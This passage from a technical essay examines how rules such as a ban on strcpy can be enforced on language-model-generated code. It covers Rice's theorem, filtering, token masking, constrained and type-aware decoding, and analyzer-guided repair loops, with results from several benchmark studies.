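2. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial property of this kind.
3. A rule is an algorithm that always stops with pass or fail.
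4. So the rule gives the wrong answer for some programs.

The second premise comes from Rice's theorem. To state it exactly, give every program a number e, and write φₑ for the function from natural numbers to natural numbers that program e computes. The function may be *partial*, meaning that it has no value for inputs on which the program runs forever. The functions that programs compute in this way are the *partial recursive functions*. Let F be a set of them that is non-trivial, which means that it contains at least one partial recursive function and leaves out at least one. In the form given in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017), the theorem is that the set

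A = { e ∈ ℕ : φₑ ∈ F }

is undecidable. No program takes a number e, always stops, and correctly answers whether e belongs to A.

Rice (1953) proved the result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* for sets of numbers that a program can list one after another. He read it as ruling out any general method for deciding such a property from the program, but added that there will of course be "special methods for particular functions".

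The theorem doesn't apply to the licence line or to the presence of the name `strcpy`. Those are properties of the text, and two programs can compute the same function although only one of them contains the name. For the same reason, it doesn't quite cover buffer overflows either, because a program that overflows can produce the same output as one that doesn't. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) mentions the property of leaving part of the memory untouched as an informal example, but the theorem stated there is about functions from inputs to outputs. Overflows need an argument of their own, which is short. Take any program a and any input i, and build a new program:

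```c
char buf[16];
simulate(a, i);
strcpy(buf, "abcdefghijklmnopqrst");
```

Here `simulate` runs `a` on `i` without overflowing a buffer. If `a` runs forever, the program never gets to `strcpy`. If `a` stops, the program copies 20 letters and a zero byte into 16 bytes. So the program overflows exactly when `a` stops on `i`. Anyone with a perfect overflow checker could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

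*A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) includes a C program that takes a polynomial with integer coefficients and tries combinations of natural numbers until the polynomial equals zero. No algorithm can determine for every polynomial whether such a solution exists, so no static analyzer can determine for every polynomial whether the program will stop. If you replaced the line that prints the solution with an oversized `strcpy`, the program would overflow a buffer exactly when the polynomial has a solution, so no static analyzer could determine for every polynomial whether the overflow occurs.

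The theorem doesn't establish how often a rule will be wrong. A rule must err on infinitely many programs, because otherwise someone could add a finite table of exceptions and make it perfect. But those programs could all be ones that nobody would write. The argument also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle a checker could run the program until it stopped or a state repeated. But one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this is impractical.

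The two programs with the 16-byte buffer prove, without the theorem, that the ban on `strcpy` makes errors. The theorem further shows that no improvement to the rule, including the data-flow analysis of the best matchers, can remove every error.

### Ways around the theorem

**Erring only towards rejection.** A rule can be sound if it fails every program whose copies it can't prove safe, although it will then reject some good code. This is consistent with the theorem, which requires only that the rule make some errors. An analyzer can also answer "unknown", but a developer who uses it as a filter still has to decide whether "unknown" should pass.

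The objection is a good defence of some rules, but not of a ban on `strcpy`. The ban misses the handwritten loop, so it produces false negatives as well as false positives. A sound rule for C would have to examine every write through a pointer or an array index, and would reject a lot of ordinary code unless its analysis was very good.

Developers could make the property checkable by restricting what the language can express, but not every restriction helps. Rice showed that his result still holds for programs that always stop, and even for the *primitive recursive* functions, which programs can compute using loops with a limit fixed before each loop begins. For example, suppose a program receives a number n, simulates program a on input i for n steps, and returns 1 if a has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program always stops, but it returns 1 for some n exactly when a stops on i,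 so no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program ever returns 1.

Restricting the language works when what remains cannot express the violation, or when every violation leaves a visible mark in the text. In plain Python, an index outside a list raises an exception instead of touching neighbouring memory. "No buffer overflow" is therefore true of every program, a trivial property in Rice's sense, and needs no check. But this replaces one undecidable question with another, whether the program will ever stop with that exception. Another option is to require a machine-checkable proof with the program, as proof assistants do.

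A ban list is also a restriction of this kind, but usually a weak one. C code that avoids `strcpy` can still overflow a buffer. The allowlist for Meta's chips is stronger, because a kernel restricted to about 200 known functions can go wrong in fewer ways, although it can still compute the wrong result.

**Rewriting until the code passes.** This reply is specific to generated code. Rice's theorem concerns all programs, whereas a developer needs only one program that does the job. If the rule rejects a safe program, the generator can write another, and a false alarm costs a little computing time instead of an afternoon of a programmer's work. With a sound rule, the reply is convincing. Every program that passes satisfies the policy, however many attempts it took. (The generator could pass by leaving out the copy altogether, so someone still has to test that the program does its job.)

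When a rule is unsound, rewriting the flagged programs can leave a higher rate of bugs than discarding them. In the first section's invented example of 100 C programs, discarding the 30 that the ban flagged left a set in which about 7% overflowed. Suppose the generator instead rewrites all 30. It repairs 9 of the 15 that overflow, but in the other 6 it only replaces `strcpy` with the handwritten loop. All 100 programs now pass, and 11 of them overflow, including the 5 that the ban originally missed. That is fewer than the original 20 but a higher rate than the 7% after discarding, and the rule no longer helps identify which programs to inspect.

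### The case for crude rules

The ban on `strcpy` is still worth keeping. The check takes almost no computing time and gives the same result every time, which a language model acting as a reviewer may not. Anyone can read Git's list of 14 names in a minute and know what the check does. When a data-flow analyzer passes a program, few developers could say which paths it followed and which it abandoned.

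A ban also removes the habit of writing `strcpy`, not just individual errors. The guarded `strcpy` above is safe because its length check matches the buffer size. If a programmer had written `strlen(name) < 16` and someone later reduced the buffer to 8 bytes, the guard would still look sensible but would let the copy overflow. A reviewer has to repeat this reasoning at every call and after every change, which is close to Jeff King's reason for Git's ban. A generator that tends to write `strcpy` can do so in thousands of places, and a single rule catches every direct call.

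This argument changes the policy slightly. The guarded `strcpy` is a false alarm to a developer who wants "no buffer overflows", but a real violation to one who wants "no copies whose safety a reviewer must work out from other lines". The ban is much closer to the second developer's requirement. Much of the disagreement about false alarms probably comes from people using the same rule to enforce different policies.

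### From a written policy to a working check

So far the rule has been easy to write once someone has chosen the name to ban. Many policies need more than a name, so someone has to turn the written policy into a program that inspects code. In *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks*, Fakorede, Siddique and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this for Android Lint, the standard static analyzer for Android apps, which accepts custom checks written in Java or Kotlin.

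One of its checks comes from the policy that apps shouldn't give a fixed seed to `SecureRandom`, Java's generator of random numbers for security purposes, because the numbers then become predictable. The condensed version that Fakorede and colleagues print works as follows:

1. Find calls to a method named `setSeed`.
2. Ignore calls without arguments.
3. Ignore calls where the method doesn't belong to `SecureRandom`.
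4. Try to compute the first argument from the code, and report the call if it is a constant.

The description of the policy contains none of these steps. Step 4 also involves a choice to count a seed as "fixed" only if it is a constant in the code. An app that reads the same seed from a settings file every time would be just as predictable, but the check would pass it.

Fakorede and colleagues started with 478 candidate checks from Android's source code to build their benchmark, LintBench. They kept those whose tests ran in their environment, passed with the working check, and failed when the researchers replaced it with code that did nothing. Four test suites still passed after that replacement. After the researchers reviewed the checks manually and set aside four as examples for prompts, 113 remained.

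Each model received the description and had to write a check that compiled and passed the original tests. The test code was withheld so that a model couldn't write a check that recognised the test cases instead of implementing the policy. In one set of experiments, the models worked from prompts alone. In another, they made a first attempt and up to four repairs, using compiler errors and messages from failed tests, with or without excerpts from Android Lint's documentation. The table gives the percentage of the 113 checks that passed.

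| Model | One attempt, description only | Best of five attempts, best prompt | With repairs | With repairs and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 14.3 | 37.2 | 50.4 | 56.6 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 13.3 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 69.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.1 | 47.8 | 66.4 | 75.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.3 | 64.6 | 80.5 | 85.0 |

The 85% relied on repairs guided by messages from tests that someone had already written. A developer with only a description wouldn't have those messages, so they couldn't expect the same result. The left-hand column is closer to their situation. The sampling settings also changed between the five attempts and the repairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of repair.

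Most first attempts by the two weaker models didn't compile, often because the code called functions that Android Lint doesn't have. With the documentation, between 92% and 99% of the checks compiled, depending on the model. But the documentation made no clear difference to whether a check that compiled also passed. That depended more on the model's overall performance, so stronger models than these four would probably do better.

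Across the repair experiments, 441 checks compiled but never passed their tests, and 383 of them (87%) failed because they missed code they should have reported. Of these, 212 reported nothing. This failure is hard for a developer to notice, because a check that never reports anything looks the same as a working check on a clean codebase. Gemini's 16 remaining failures in its best configuration were all misses, and five more attempts at each fixed none of them.

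However, the 87% probably understates false alarms. To avoid penalising differences in wording, Fakorede and colleagues relaxed many of the tests to require only that a check report the expected type of problem. The relaxed tests didn't penalise extra reports, so only tests on clean code could catch a false alarm, and some checks had fewer of those than others. A generated check that reported too much could therefore pass, while one that reported too little usually failed.

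Of the 152 checks that reached manual review, the researchers marked 22 as under-specified because their descriptions left out something the tests required. For example, the description of `InvalidAnalyticsName` refers to separate documentation for the naming rules without stating them. Another 13 had complete descriptions, but their tests also required the model to implement other checks. In the experiments with repairs and documentation, the models passed 12.1% of these 35 rejected checks, compared with 71.5% of the 113 that stayed in the benchmark. A developer who writes a policy in one sentence may also leave out part of the rule, and even a better model may then have to guess what is missing.

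## Filtering finished code and constraining it as it is written

Developers can enforce a rule without changing the model. In *rejection sampling*, software samples a complete program, checks it, and starts again if it fails. In constrained decoding, the software restricts which tokens the model can choose at each step, so that the model never writes a violation. Both methods can produce code that always passes the rule, but they don't produce the same code.

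### Sample, check, discard

If each sample passes the rule with probability p, independently of the others, the filter needs 1/p tries on average. In the first section's example, a program with 50 string copies and a 1% chance of `strcpy` at each passes about 61% of the time, so the filter needs an average of 1.7 tries. With 500 copies, only about 0.7% of programs pass, and the average rises to 152 tries. A filter is therefore practical for single functions but not for long programs, unless developers check the code in pieces. Filtering also requires some randomness in generation, because software that always takes the most probable token will produce the same rejected program every time.

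Filtering out programs that fail the rule does not change the relative odds of those that pass, so accepted code follows the model's own distribution given that the rule holds. If the model writes program x with probability P(x), and its programs pass the rule with probability p, then a passing program x makes up a share P(x)/p of the accepted programs. The drawback is that the software may have to reject any number of samples before it accepts one (*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, 2025).

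When a rule bans certain names, the software can at least stop as soon as one appears. This saves computing time without changing which programs pass.

### Blocking a name while the model writes

A *token mask* prevents the model from writing a banned phrase, however strongly the code so far suggests it. Before each token is drawn, the software finds the tokens that would complete the phrase and lowers their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero. It then rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. Because the mask still works by matching text, it has the same false alarms and misses as a text search.

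A banned name may also consist of several tokens. If the vocabulary splits `strcpy` into `str` and `cpy`, masking `str` everywhere would also rule out `strlen`, so the software has to mask `cpy` only where the text so far ends in `str`. But the model could also write the name as `st` and `rcpy`, so a reliable mask compares characters instead of matching one fixed token sequence.

A banned name is harder to block when a permitted name begins with it. Suppose the rule bans `strcpy` but allows `strcpy_s`. The software can't mask `cpy` after `str`, because the model may be about to write the permitted name. It has to allow all six letters and then mask every token that would end the name there, such as an opening parenthesis. The model then has to continue with a longer name. It may write `strcpy_s`, which some C libraries lack, or invent `strcpy_safe`, which won't compile.

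*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of masking tokens regardless of context. In the party game Taboo, a player has to describe a target word without using the forbidden words on a card. The researchers had two open-weight models play 194 Italian cards. In one condition, the software listed tokens for each card in advance and masked them at every step. The list contained every token that began with the stem of a forbidden word, and every token that matched the beginning of such a stem.

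One card forbade the phrase *per la miseria*, an expression of surprise. Because *per* ("for") and *la* ("the") are short words, the card's ban masked 2,171 tokens, including `permitting` and `larghezza` ("width"). The average card masked 469 of the 262,145 tokens in the vocabulary. In another condition, the software checked only completed words and went back to the start of any forbidden word, which left the harmless tokens available.

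Gemma 3 4B followed the rules of the game in 91.2% of its descriptions when the prompt listed the forbidden words. This rose to 98.5% with the fixed mask and 96.4% with the check on completed words. All the descriptions that still failed under either constraint contained the target word itself, which neither constraint covered and the prompt hadn't explicitly forbidden.

This leak was much more common with gpt-oss-20b. When it answered without reasoning first, the fixed mask eliminated the forbidden words, but 17.5% of the descriptions gave away the target, compared with 3.1% under prompting. With reasoning, prompting alone reached 97.4% compliance, ahead of the fixed mask at 92.3% and the check on completed words at 87.1%. A mask guarantees only that the listed words are absent. The probability it takes from them goes to whatever else the model was likely to write, which may break a rule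 the list doesn't cover. In C, a model prevented from writing `strcpy` may use a safe alternative or the handwritten loop from the previous section.

### How masking changes the mix of programs

Masking also changes how often the model takes each approach to a task. Suppose a model has to write a function that stores a user's name. It begins by declaring a fixed-size buffer (opening A) with probability 0.9, and then calls `strcpy` 99% of the time. It begins by measuring the name and allocating enough memory (opening B) with probability 0.1, and then never calls `strcpy`.

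A sample passes the ban with probability

p = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109

so the filter needs about 9.2 tries on average. Opening A accounts for 0.009 of this 0.109, or 8.3% of accepted programs. A mask that acts only when the model is about to write `strcpy` comes too late to affect the choice of opening.

| Method | Share with opening A | Share with opening B | Programs started per accepted program |
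|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 8.3% | 91.7% | 9.2 |
| Mask at `strcpy` | 90% | 10% | 1 |

This difference can affect security. Suppose half of the programs that begin with A and avoid `strcpy` use an unsafe handwritten loop, while all those that begin with B are safe. About 4% of the filtered programs would then overflow, compared with 45% of the masked ones, although every program in both groups passes the rule. If programs that begin with B were unsafe more often than those that begin with A, filtering would produce more overflows than masking. Filtering preserves the model's relative probabilities among passing programs, which may favor safe or unsafe code.

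The general formula is short. At step i of a program x, let Zᵢ(x) be the total probability that the model gives to the permitted tokens. Masking divides the probability of the chosen token by Zᵢ(x) at every step, so the probability of the whole program becomes

Q(x) = P(x) / (Z₁(x) · Z₂(x) · … · Zₙ(x))

Masking makes a program that begins with A and avoids `strcpy` 100 times more likely, because the permitted tokens at one step had a total probability of 0.01. It doesn't change the probability of a program that begins with B, because the mask never applies there. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the same distortion from the ratio between the probabilities of two valid outputs. Masking preserves that ratio only if the product of the Zᵢ, the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step i, is the same for both outputs.

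The model doesn't have to favour the bad opening for this to happen. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the grammar allows only 17 strings of five binary digits, and the model gives equal probability to each of them. Sixteen begin with 1, and the other is 00000. Each should come up with probability 1/17. Under masking, 00000 comes up half the time, because masking permits both first digits and a string that starts with 0 can only continue with zeros.

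To reproduce the filter's distribution, the software would have to weight each token by the probability that the program will pass if the model continues from there. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025), following an analysis by Park and colleagues (2024), calls this probability *expected future grammaticality*. For the two openings, the weighted values are 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 1, which again gives the filter's 8.3%. The example supplies the 0.01, but for a real program the software would have to add up the probabilities of all possible continuations, so in practice it has to estimate the weights.

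One way to do this is to learn from rejected samples. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes exact samplers that avoid beginnings already known to fail. If the first attempt starts with opening A and calls `strcpy`, such a sampler can subtract the probability of that whole path, 0.891, from later draws. This leaves A with a weight of 0.009 and removes the only failing path, so the second attempt is certain to pass. The average number of tries falls from 9.2 to 1.9, and the accepted programs still follow the right distribution. Real code can go wrong in many more places, so the savings would usually be smaller.

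### Constrained Beam Sampling

A mask can enforce a ban, but it can't ensure that a required phrase appears. If the software stopped the model from ending the program until the phrase had appeared, the model might write something else indefinitely. Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024) developed a method for both kinds of rule in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*. They tested it on CodeGuard+, their benchmark of 91 prompts in C, C++ and Python covering 34 CWE classes. Each prompt is the beginning of a program in which a particular weakness is likely, and each has unit tests.

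The researchers specified positive key phrases, which the code should contain, and negative ones, which it should not. These are some of them:

| Task | Positive phrase | Negative phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Format numbers as a string in C | `snprintf` | `sprintf` |
| Read a field from a user's data in Python | `yaml.safe_load` | `yaml.load` |
| Return the array element at a user's index | `if (i >= 0 && i < size)`, with the program's own names | none |
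| Copy memory from one block to another | `memcpy` | none |
| Save the contents of a buffer to a file, without using the buffer after freeing it | none | `buffer` |

Each of these phrases suits only one prompt. The ban on `buffer` makes sense only in a program where the freed memory has that name. Microsoft added `memcpy`, the required function, to its banned list. Fu and colleagues wanted the model to use `memcpy` "in a safe way", but the phrase alone can't express that condition.

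Their method, *Constrained Beam Sampling*, develops several partial programs, called beams, at the same time. The experiments used 25. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It extends the beams with tokens sampled from the model, while blocking tokens that might lead to a negative phrase.
2. It creates further candidates by appending tokens from the positive phrases, whether or not the model would have chosen them.
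3. It groups all the candidates by how much of the positive phrases they have completed.
4. It keeps likely candidates from each group, until it has 25 beams for the next step.

The grouping matters because a forced token is often improbable. If the software ranked all candidates by probability alone, it would usually drop a beam that had just received the first piece of `snprintf` and keep one that continued naturally. Grouping also keeps some beams without forced tokens, so the model can still reach a suitable place for the phrase.

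Constrained Beam Sampling doesn't guarantee that the finished program satisfies the constraints, so Fu and colleagues added a filter. For each prompt, they kept generating until they had 10 programs that satisfied the constraints or had made 100 attempts. The unconstrained models generated 10 programs per prompt, with no filter. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the new decoding method from that of the filter. That would have required a comparison with unconstrained models that used the same filter.

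### Code that is secure and also works

To score the results, Fu and colleagues defined *secure-pass@k*. For each prompt, let n be the number of generated programs and s the number that pass both the unit tests and the security check. Then secure-pass@k is the average over all prompts of

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. It estimates the probability that at least one of k programs both works and is secure. For k = 1 the expression reduces to s/n, so if 4 of 10 programs pass both checks, secure-pass@1 is 40%. If k = 2, the score is 1 − 15/45, or 67%.

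The researchers introduced the measure because of results for SVEN, an earlier defence by He and Vechev. SVEN puts a short sequence of trained vectors before the prompt to steer the model towards secure code. Its original security rate was the share of distinct, compiling programs that were secure, so a model that wrote one secure program and nine copies of the same vulnerable one would score 50%. The rate also ignored whether a program did what the prompt asked. Asked for a function to ping a web address, the model with SVEN wrote only comments, which counted as secure.

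With ordinary sampling, SVEN raised the security rate of the model CodeGen-2.7B from 53.7% to 71.9%. It raised secure-pass@1, which also requires the code to work, only from 26.1% to 29.1%.

The next table compares Constrained Beam Sampling with beam sampling without constraints. All values are percentages.

| Model | Tests passed, unconstrained | Tests passed, constrained | secure-pass@1, unconstrained | secure-pass@1, constrained |
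|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2.7B | 61.4 | 61.1 | 33.8 | 51.3 |
| CodeGen-2.7B with SVEN | 55.2 | 54.2 | 36.3 | 46.3 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 77.6 | 70.8 | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 81.7 | 69.8 | 49.0 | 60.9 |

These models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones. Their scores are out of date, but the trade-off is still of interest. With constraints, CodeLlama wrote fewer working programs, but more that were both working and secure. The share that worked but failed the security check fell from about 33% to 9%. CodeGen's secure-pass@1 rose more, and its test results barely fell.

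Someone who already knew the weakness chose the required phrases for each prompt. Fu and colleagues say that an undergraduate security course is enough preparation, but a developer also has to notice that a task needs a bounds check before requiring one. GPT-4 scored 47.5% on secure-pass@1, below every constrained model in their study except CodeGen with SVEN, but it was not given the phrases, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. The security check used two static analyzers, CodeQL and Sonar, and counted a program as vulnerable if either flagged it. Some of the required phrases may be names that these analyzers look for.

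Fu and colleagues also adapted MuCoLa, a method that revises all the tokens of a program together instead of writing from left to right. On StarCoder2-3B it lowered the share of programs that passed their tests to 46.1%. It had trouble with long phrases, small differences in punctuation (such as `[` and `(`), and position. A sentence can mention a book almost anywhere, but a check for a null pointer has to come before the program uses the pointer.

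### Allowlists that follow the code

The phrases in CodeGuard+ stay the same throughout a program. *Monitor-Guided Decoding of Code LMs with Static Analysis of Repository Context* (Agrawal, Kanade and colleagues, 2023) uses a static analyzer to generate a new allowlist whenever one is needed. The main application is Java code in which the model has just written an object's name and a dot. The next name must be a field or method of that object, but the object's definition may be in another file that the model hasn't seen. In one example, two models wrote `host` and `port` after an object that had neither.

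A program called a monitor detects the dot and gets from the analyzer all the names that the object's type allows. It then masks every token that doesn't begin one of those names. If the permitted names are `getName` and `getId`, the model can write `get`, and the monitor then keeps only the remainders `Name` and `Id`. A token may also finish the name and include the next symbol, as in `Name(`. Once the name is complete, the monitor stops masking tokens until the next dot.

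Agrawal and colleagues tested this on 1,420 methods from 100 Java repositories. They gave each model six attempts at each method and counted a success if at least one compiled. The success rate rose from 60.0% to 73.0% for SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and from 62.7% to 74.3% for the much larger text-davinci-003. The rest of the code was unconstrained, so a method could still fail to compile for other reasons.

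The guarantee also depends on the analyzer's accuracy. Unfinished code is difficult to analyze, and the heuristics that code editors use can suggest wrong names or leave out correct ones. In a small test with ten examples, Agrawal and colleagues extended the approach to other requirements, including the order of calls. For example, a monitor can prevent the program from reading a file after closing it. A list of names can't express such a requirement, but meeting it still doesn't establish that the program does what the user asked.

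### Grammars and types

*Grammar-constrained decoding* applies to the entire program. At each step, the software permits a token only if the text so far can still become a syntactically valid program. If L is the set of valid programs, the permitted beginnings form its *prefix language*:

Lᵖ = { s : there is a text t such that s followed by t is in L }

Constraining code as it is written requires a parser that can distinguish an unfinished program from one that no further code could make valid. An ordinary compiler is unsuitable because it rejects almost every unfinished program.

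For general-purpose code, however, enforcing correct syntax prevents only a small share of compilation errors. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that, on average, only 6% of compilation errors in TypeScript written by models were syntactic. The other 94% were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that expects a string. The researchers built a decoder that enforces type rules as well as syntax.

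In one of their examples, the unfinished code ends with `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes a string. Continuing with `, 10)` would be syntactically valid but cause a type error. The decoder searches for operations that turn a number into a string and finds `.toString()`, so it allows a token that begins this continuation. To save time, it draws one token from the model and tests only that. If the token fails, the decoder sets its probability to zero and draws again. In a test with the model Gemma 2 2B, the first draw was acceptable 99.4% of the time. When the researchers instead tested the whole vocabulary at every step, no program finished within five minutes.

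The decoder guarantees a well-typed program only if the model reaches the end of it, and only within the part of TypeScript that the decoder supports. After the decoder blocks its preferred token, the model can get stuck in a loop, adding pointless operations until it runs out of time. According to *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, endless repetition also occurs when software forces a model's output into a fixed data format, and more often with smaller models.

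Mündler and colleagues tested six models on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Compilation errors fell by 75.3% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. When models wrote code from a description, the number of programs that passed their tests rose by an average of 3.5%. The median time per task grew by 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP.

### When the constraint rejects good code

A later paper, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026), tested the same TypeScript decoder with the same six models and found the opposite effect on whether the code worked. It used ten runs at each of three temperatures (a setting for how random the sampling is). Unconstrained models passed more tests in every configuration, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in two of them. On HumanEval at the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5-32B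 solved 82.3% of the tasks without constraints and 72.3% with them, whereas Mündler and colleagues had reported an increase from 79.6% to 81.8% with constraints. Differences in set-up may explain part of the disagreement, but Biagiola and colleagues also found a way the decoder does harm.

The decoder is not complete, in the sense of the previous section, because it rejects some valid programs. For example, it doesn't support calling a function before its definition, which TypeScript allows. In one task, Gemma 2 2B wrote a call to `isPalindrome`, a helper function it defined further down. The decoder would block that name after the first two letters. The model then completed `is` as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. It later defined a helper called `isN` but never called it. The program compiled but gave wrong answers.

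Gemma wrote 4,231 programs without constraints that compiled, and the decoder's type checker would have rejected 982 of them (23%). Constrained runs also hit their time or token limits much more often. But for Qwen at the lowest temperature, only about 3.5% of runs did so, while the success rate fell by 10 percentage points, so these limits can't account for the whole loss.

Biagiola and colleagues then tested TOML, a simple configuration file format for which they could write a complete constraint. Constrained decoding beat unconstrained decoding by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model, which suggests that stronger models benefit less from even a complete constraint. When they removed features from the constraint so that it rejected some valid files, performance fell by as much as 97%. Since the decoding method stayed the same, this suggests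 that the harm came from the false alarms.

A false alarm therefore does more harm during decoding than in a filter. If a filter wrongly rejects 23% of the good programs, the software needs about 30% more samples on average, but the model still wrote the accepted programs freely. A decoder with the same fault makes the model write code that it would rarely have written, and nobody sees an alert because the result passes the rule. False alarms are unevenly spread, however, so a filter can need many more samples on some tasks. On 37 of the 159 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 10% of Gemma's programs passed the decoder's type checker, so a filter would have needed more than ten tries on average for each.

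A mask on `strcpy` can cause the same problem. The previous section's safe program checks the length of `name` before it calls `strcpy`. If the mask blocks that call, the model might instead write `memcpy(buf, name, strlen(name))`, which makes the program faulty because it copies the characters but not the zero byte that ends the string. A filter would also have discarded the correct program, but it wouldn't have caused this substitution.

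### Access to the model's probabilities

A filter needs only the finished text, so it works with any model, including one available only through a commercial interface. The decoding methods need the probabilities at every step, or at least some control over them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has this access, but commercial interfaces return the sampled tokens without the complete distribution, as Mündler and colleagues noted in 2025. Providers can build constraints into their own software, and some have done so for JSON schemas, which define the structure of a data file. A customer can't add a private list of banned functions to the decoder in the same way.

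Agrawal and colleagues offer an approximate version of their monitor for interfaces that let customers mask a limited number of tokens. If the customer has to choose those tokens before generation starts, the result is a context-free ban like the one in the Taboo experiment, with the same risk of blocking harmless words. Most users of a closed model can therefore only filter the finished code. But if an agent has written several hundred lines and only one calls `strcpy`, it is wasteful to discard them all to remove that call.

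## Returning rule violations to the model for repair

Instead of discarding a program that breaks a rule, the software can show the model the alert and ask for a corrected version. The usual loop has five steps:

1. The model writes a program from the prompt.
2. A static analyzer checks the program.
3. If there are no alerts, the loop stops and returns the program.
4. Otherwise, the software adds the program and its alerts to the prompt, and the model writes a new version.
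5. The loop goes back to step 2, unless it has used up its budget of rounds or tokens.

A program that leaves the loop at step 3 passes the rules, as does one that passes a filter. If the budget runs out, someone has to decide whether to accept a program that still has alerts. A loop that checks only for alerts can also stop on an empty file, or on one with a syntax error if the analyzer needs a syntax tree, because neither produces any.

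### Repair without a model

Some repairs are so mechanical that the tool can make them itself. *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis* (Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for calls to library functions that don't exist, such as `pd.read_exel` instead of `pd.read_excel`. The tool imports each library the code uses and lists its functions. It then parses the generated code, without running it, and looks up every call. If a name isn't on the list, the tool replaces it with the listed name that is the fewest letter edits away. If the code calls `read_csv` without importing pandas, the tool adds the import.

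The researchers tested it on 200 short Python programs written by GPT-5, of which 161 contained errors of this kind. The tool found 141 of the errors (87.6%) and corrected 124 (77.0%). It raised no false alarms on the 39 clean programs, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%. Checking and repairing the whole set took less than 0.2 seconds.

| Error | Programs | Found | Corrected |
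|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 48 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| Misspelt function | 110 | 84.5% | 70.0% |
| Wrong function for the file type | 3 | 33.3% | 0% |

The tool sometimes substituted a real function that was wrong for the task, such as changing `np.arrya` to `np.array` when the task needed `np.mean`. The test programs were also examples of the errors the tool targets, so the 77% may not hold for the mistakes models make in ordinary use.

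Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, studied mistakes that six models made on three sets of programming tasks. Between 8.1% and 40% of responses used library features that don't exist. The type checkers Mypy and Pyright found between 14% and 85% of these, depending on the model and the tasks. After inspecting 600 cases by hand, the researchers estimated that static methods could catch at most 48.5% to 77%, depending on the set of tasks. Some of the other errors depended on input data that the code doesn't show.

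They then had a model, o3-mini, repair the 5,502 programs that had failed when run, with messages from a type checker in some conditions and without any in another. For GPT-4's programs on DS-1000, a set of data-science tasks, the share that passed their tests rose from 47.7% to 48.7% with Pyright's messages and to 49.3% without any tool. Repair without a tool produced more passing programs than repair with Pyright in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and task set. One likely reason is that when a type checker misses an error, the model has nothing to repair.

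The study also measured invented features as a share of the errors left after repair. On the Odex task set, this share roughly doubled for the model Granite 3B, from 24.0% to between 46.6% and 48.9%. Repair may not have added invented features, because the share also rises when repair removes other errors faster than invented ones.

The two studies used different errors, so they can't show whether the tool or the model is better at repair. A tool works well when the flagged text nearly determines its replacement, as with a misspelt name. But someone has to write the repair for each rule. In *CodeCureAgent*, Joos, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) tested Sorald on 1,000 alerts from the Java analyzer SonarQube. Sorald has handwritten repairs for 30 of SonarQube's rules, and these covered only 62 of the alerts. For 43 of those, its repair compiled, removed the alert without causing a new one, and passed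 the project's tests.

### Three benchmarks with independent oracles

Security alerts are usually harder to repair than misspelt names, and it is harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Researchers who count the remaining alerts are judging the loop by the same number it was built to reduce. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, avoided this by using oracles that don't depend on the analyzer. They chose three Python benchmarks that differ in how well alerts match real weaknesses.

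SecEvalPlus has 140 tasks, each with separate tests for whether the program works and whether it is secure. Many of the weaknesses it targets have no identifiable pattern in the code's text, so analyzers rarely raise an alert.

Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) introduced *BaxBench*, in which a model writes the server side of a web application, such as a calculator that other programs can call over the network. They start each generated application in an isolated container, run functional tests, and then attack it with exploits written by security experts. They rejected static analyzers as a measure of security because the analyzers raise false alarms and miss vulnerabilities, whereas a successful exploit proves that the application is vulnerable. Lunghi and colleagues used the 84 Python tasks that need only one file.

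*RiskyPy* favours static analysis by design. Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) had a model write tasks that combine risky activities such as running shell commands, parsing XML and querying databases. They kept a task only if a small model could write a working solution and Bandit or Semgrep flagged a stronger model's solution. The published set has 101 tasks, and Lunghi and colleagues used a version with 73.

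RiskyPy includes no exploits, so GPT-5.1 judged whether each program worked and whether it was secure. To check its security verdicts, two software engineers labelled the same 50 programs. The engineers agreed with each other on only 33, and GPT-5.1 gave the same label on 28 of those. Across all 50, its verdict matched one engineer's label on 37 programs and the other's on 36. Its verdicts are therefore a reasonable measure of security, but a noisier one than exploits.

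### Five ways to use an alert, or none

Lunghi and colleagues compared the following strategies with a baseline that generates the program once:

- **Self-Refine** uses no analyzer. The model criticises its own program and rewrites it until it finds no more problems.
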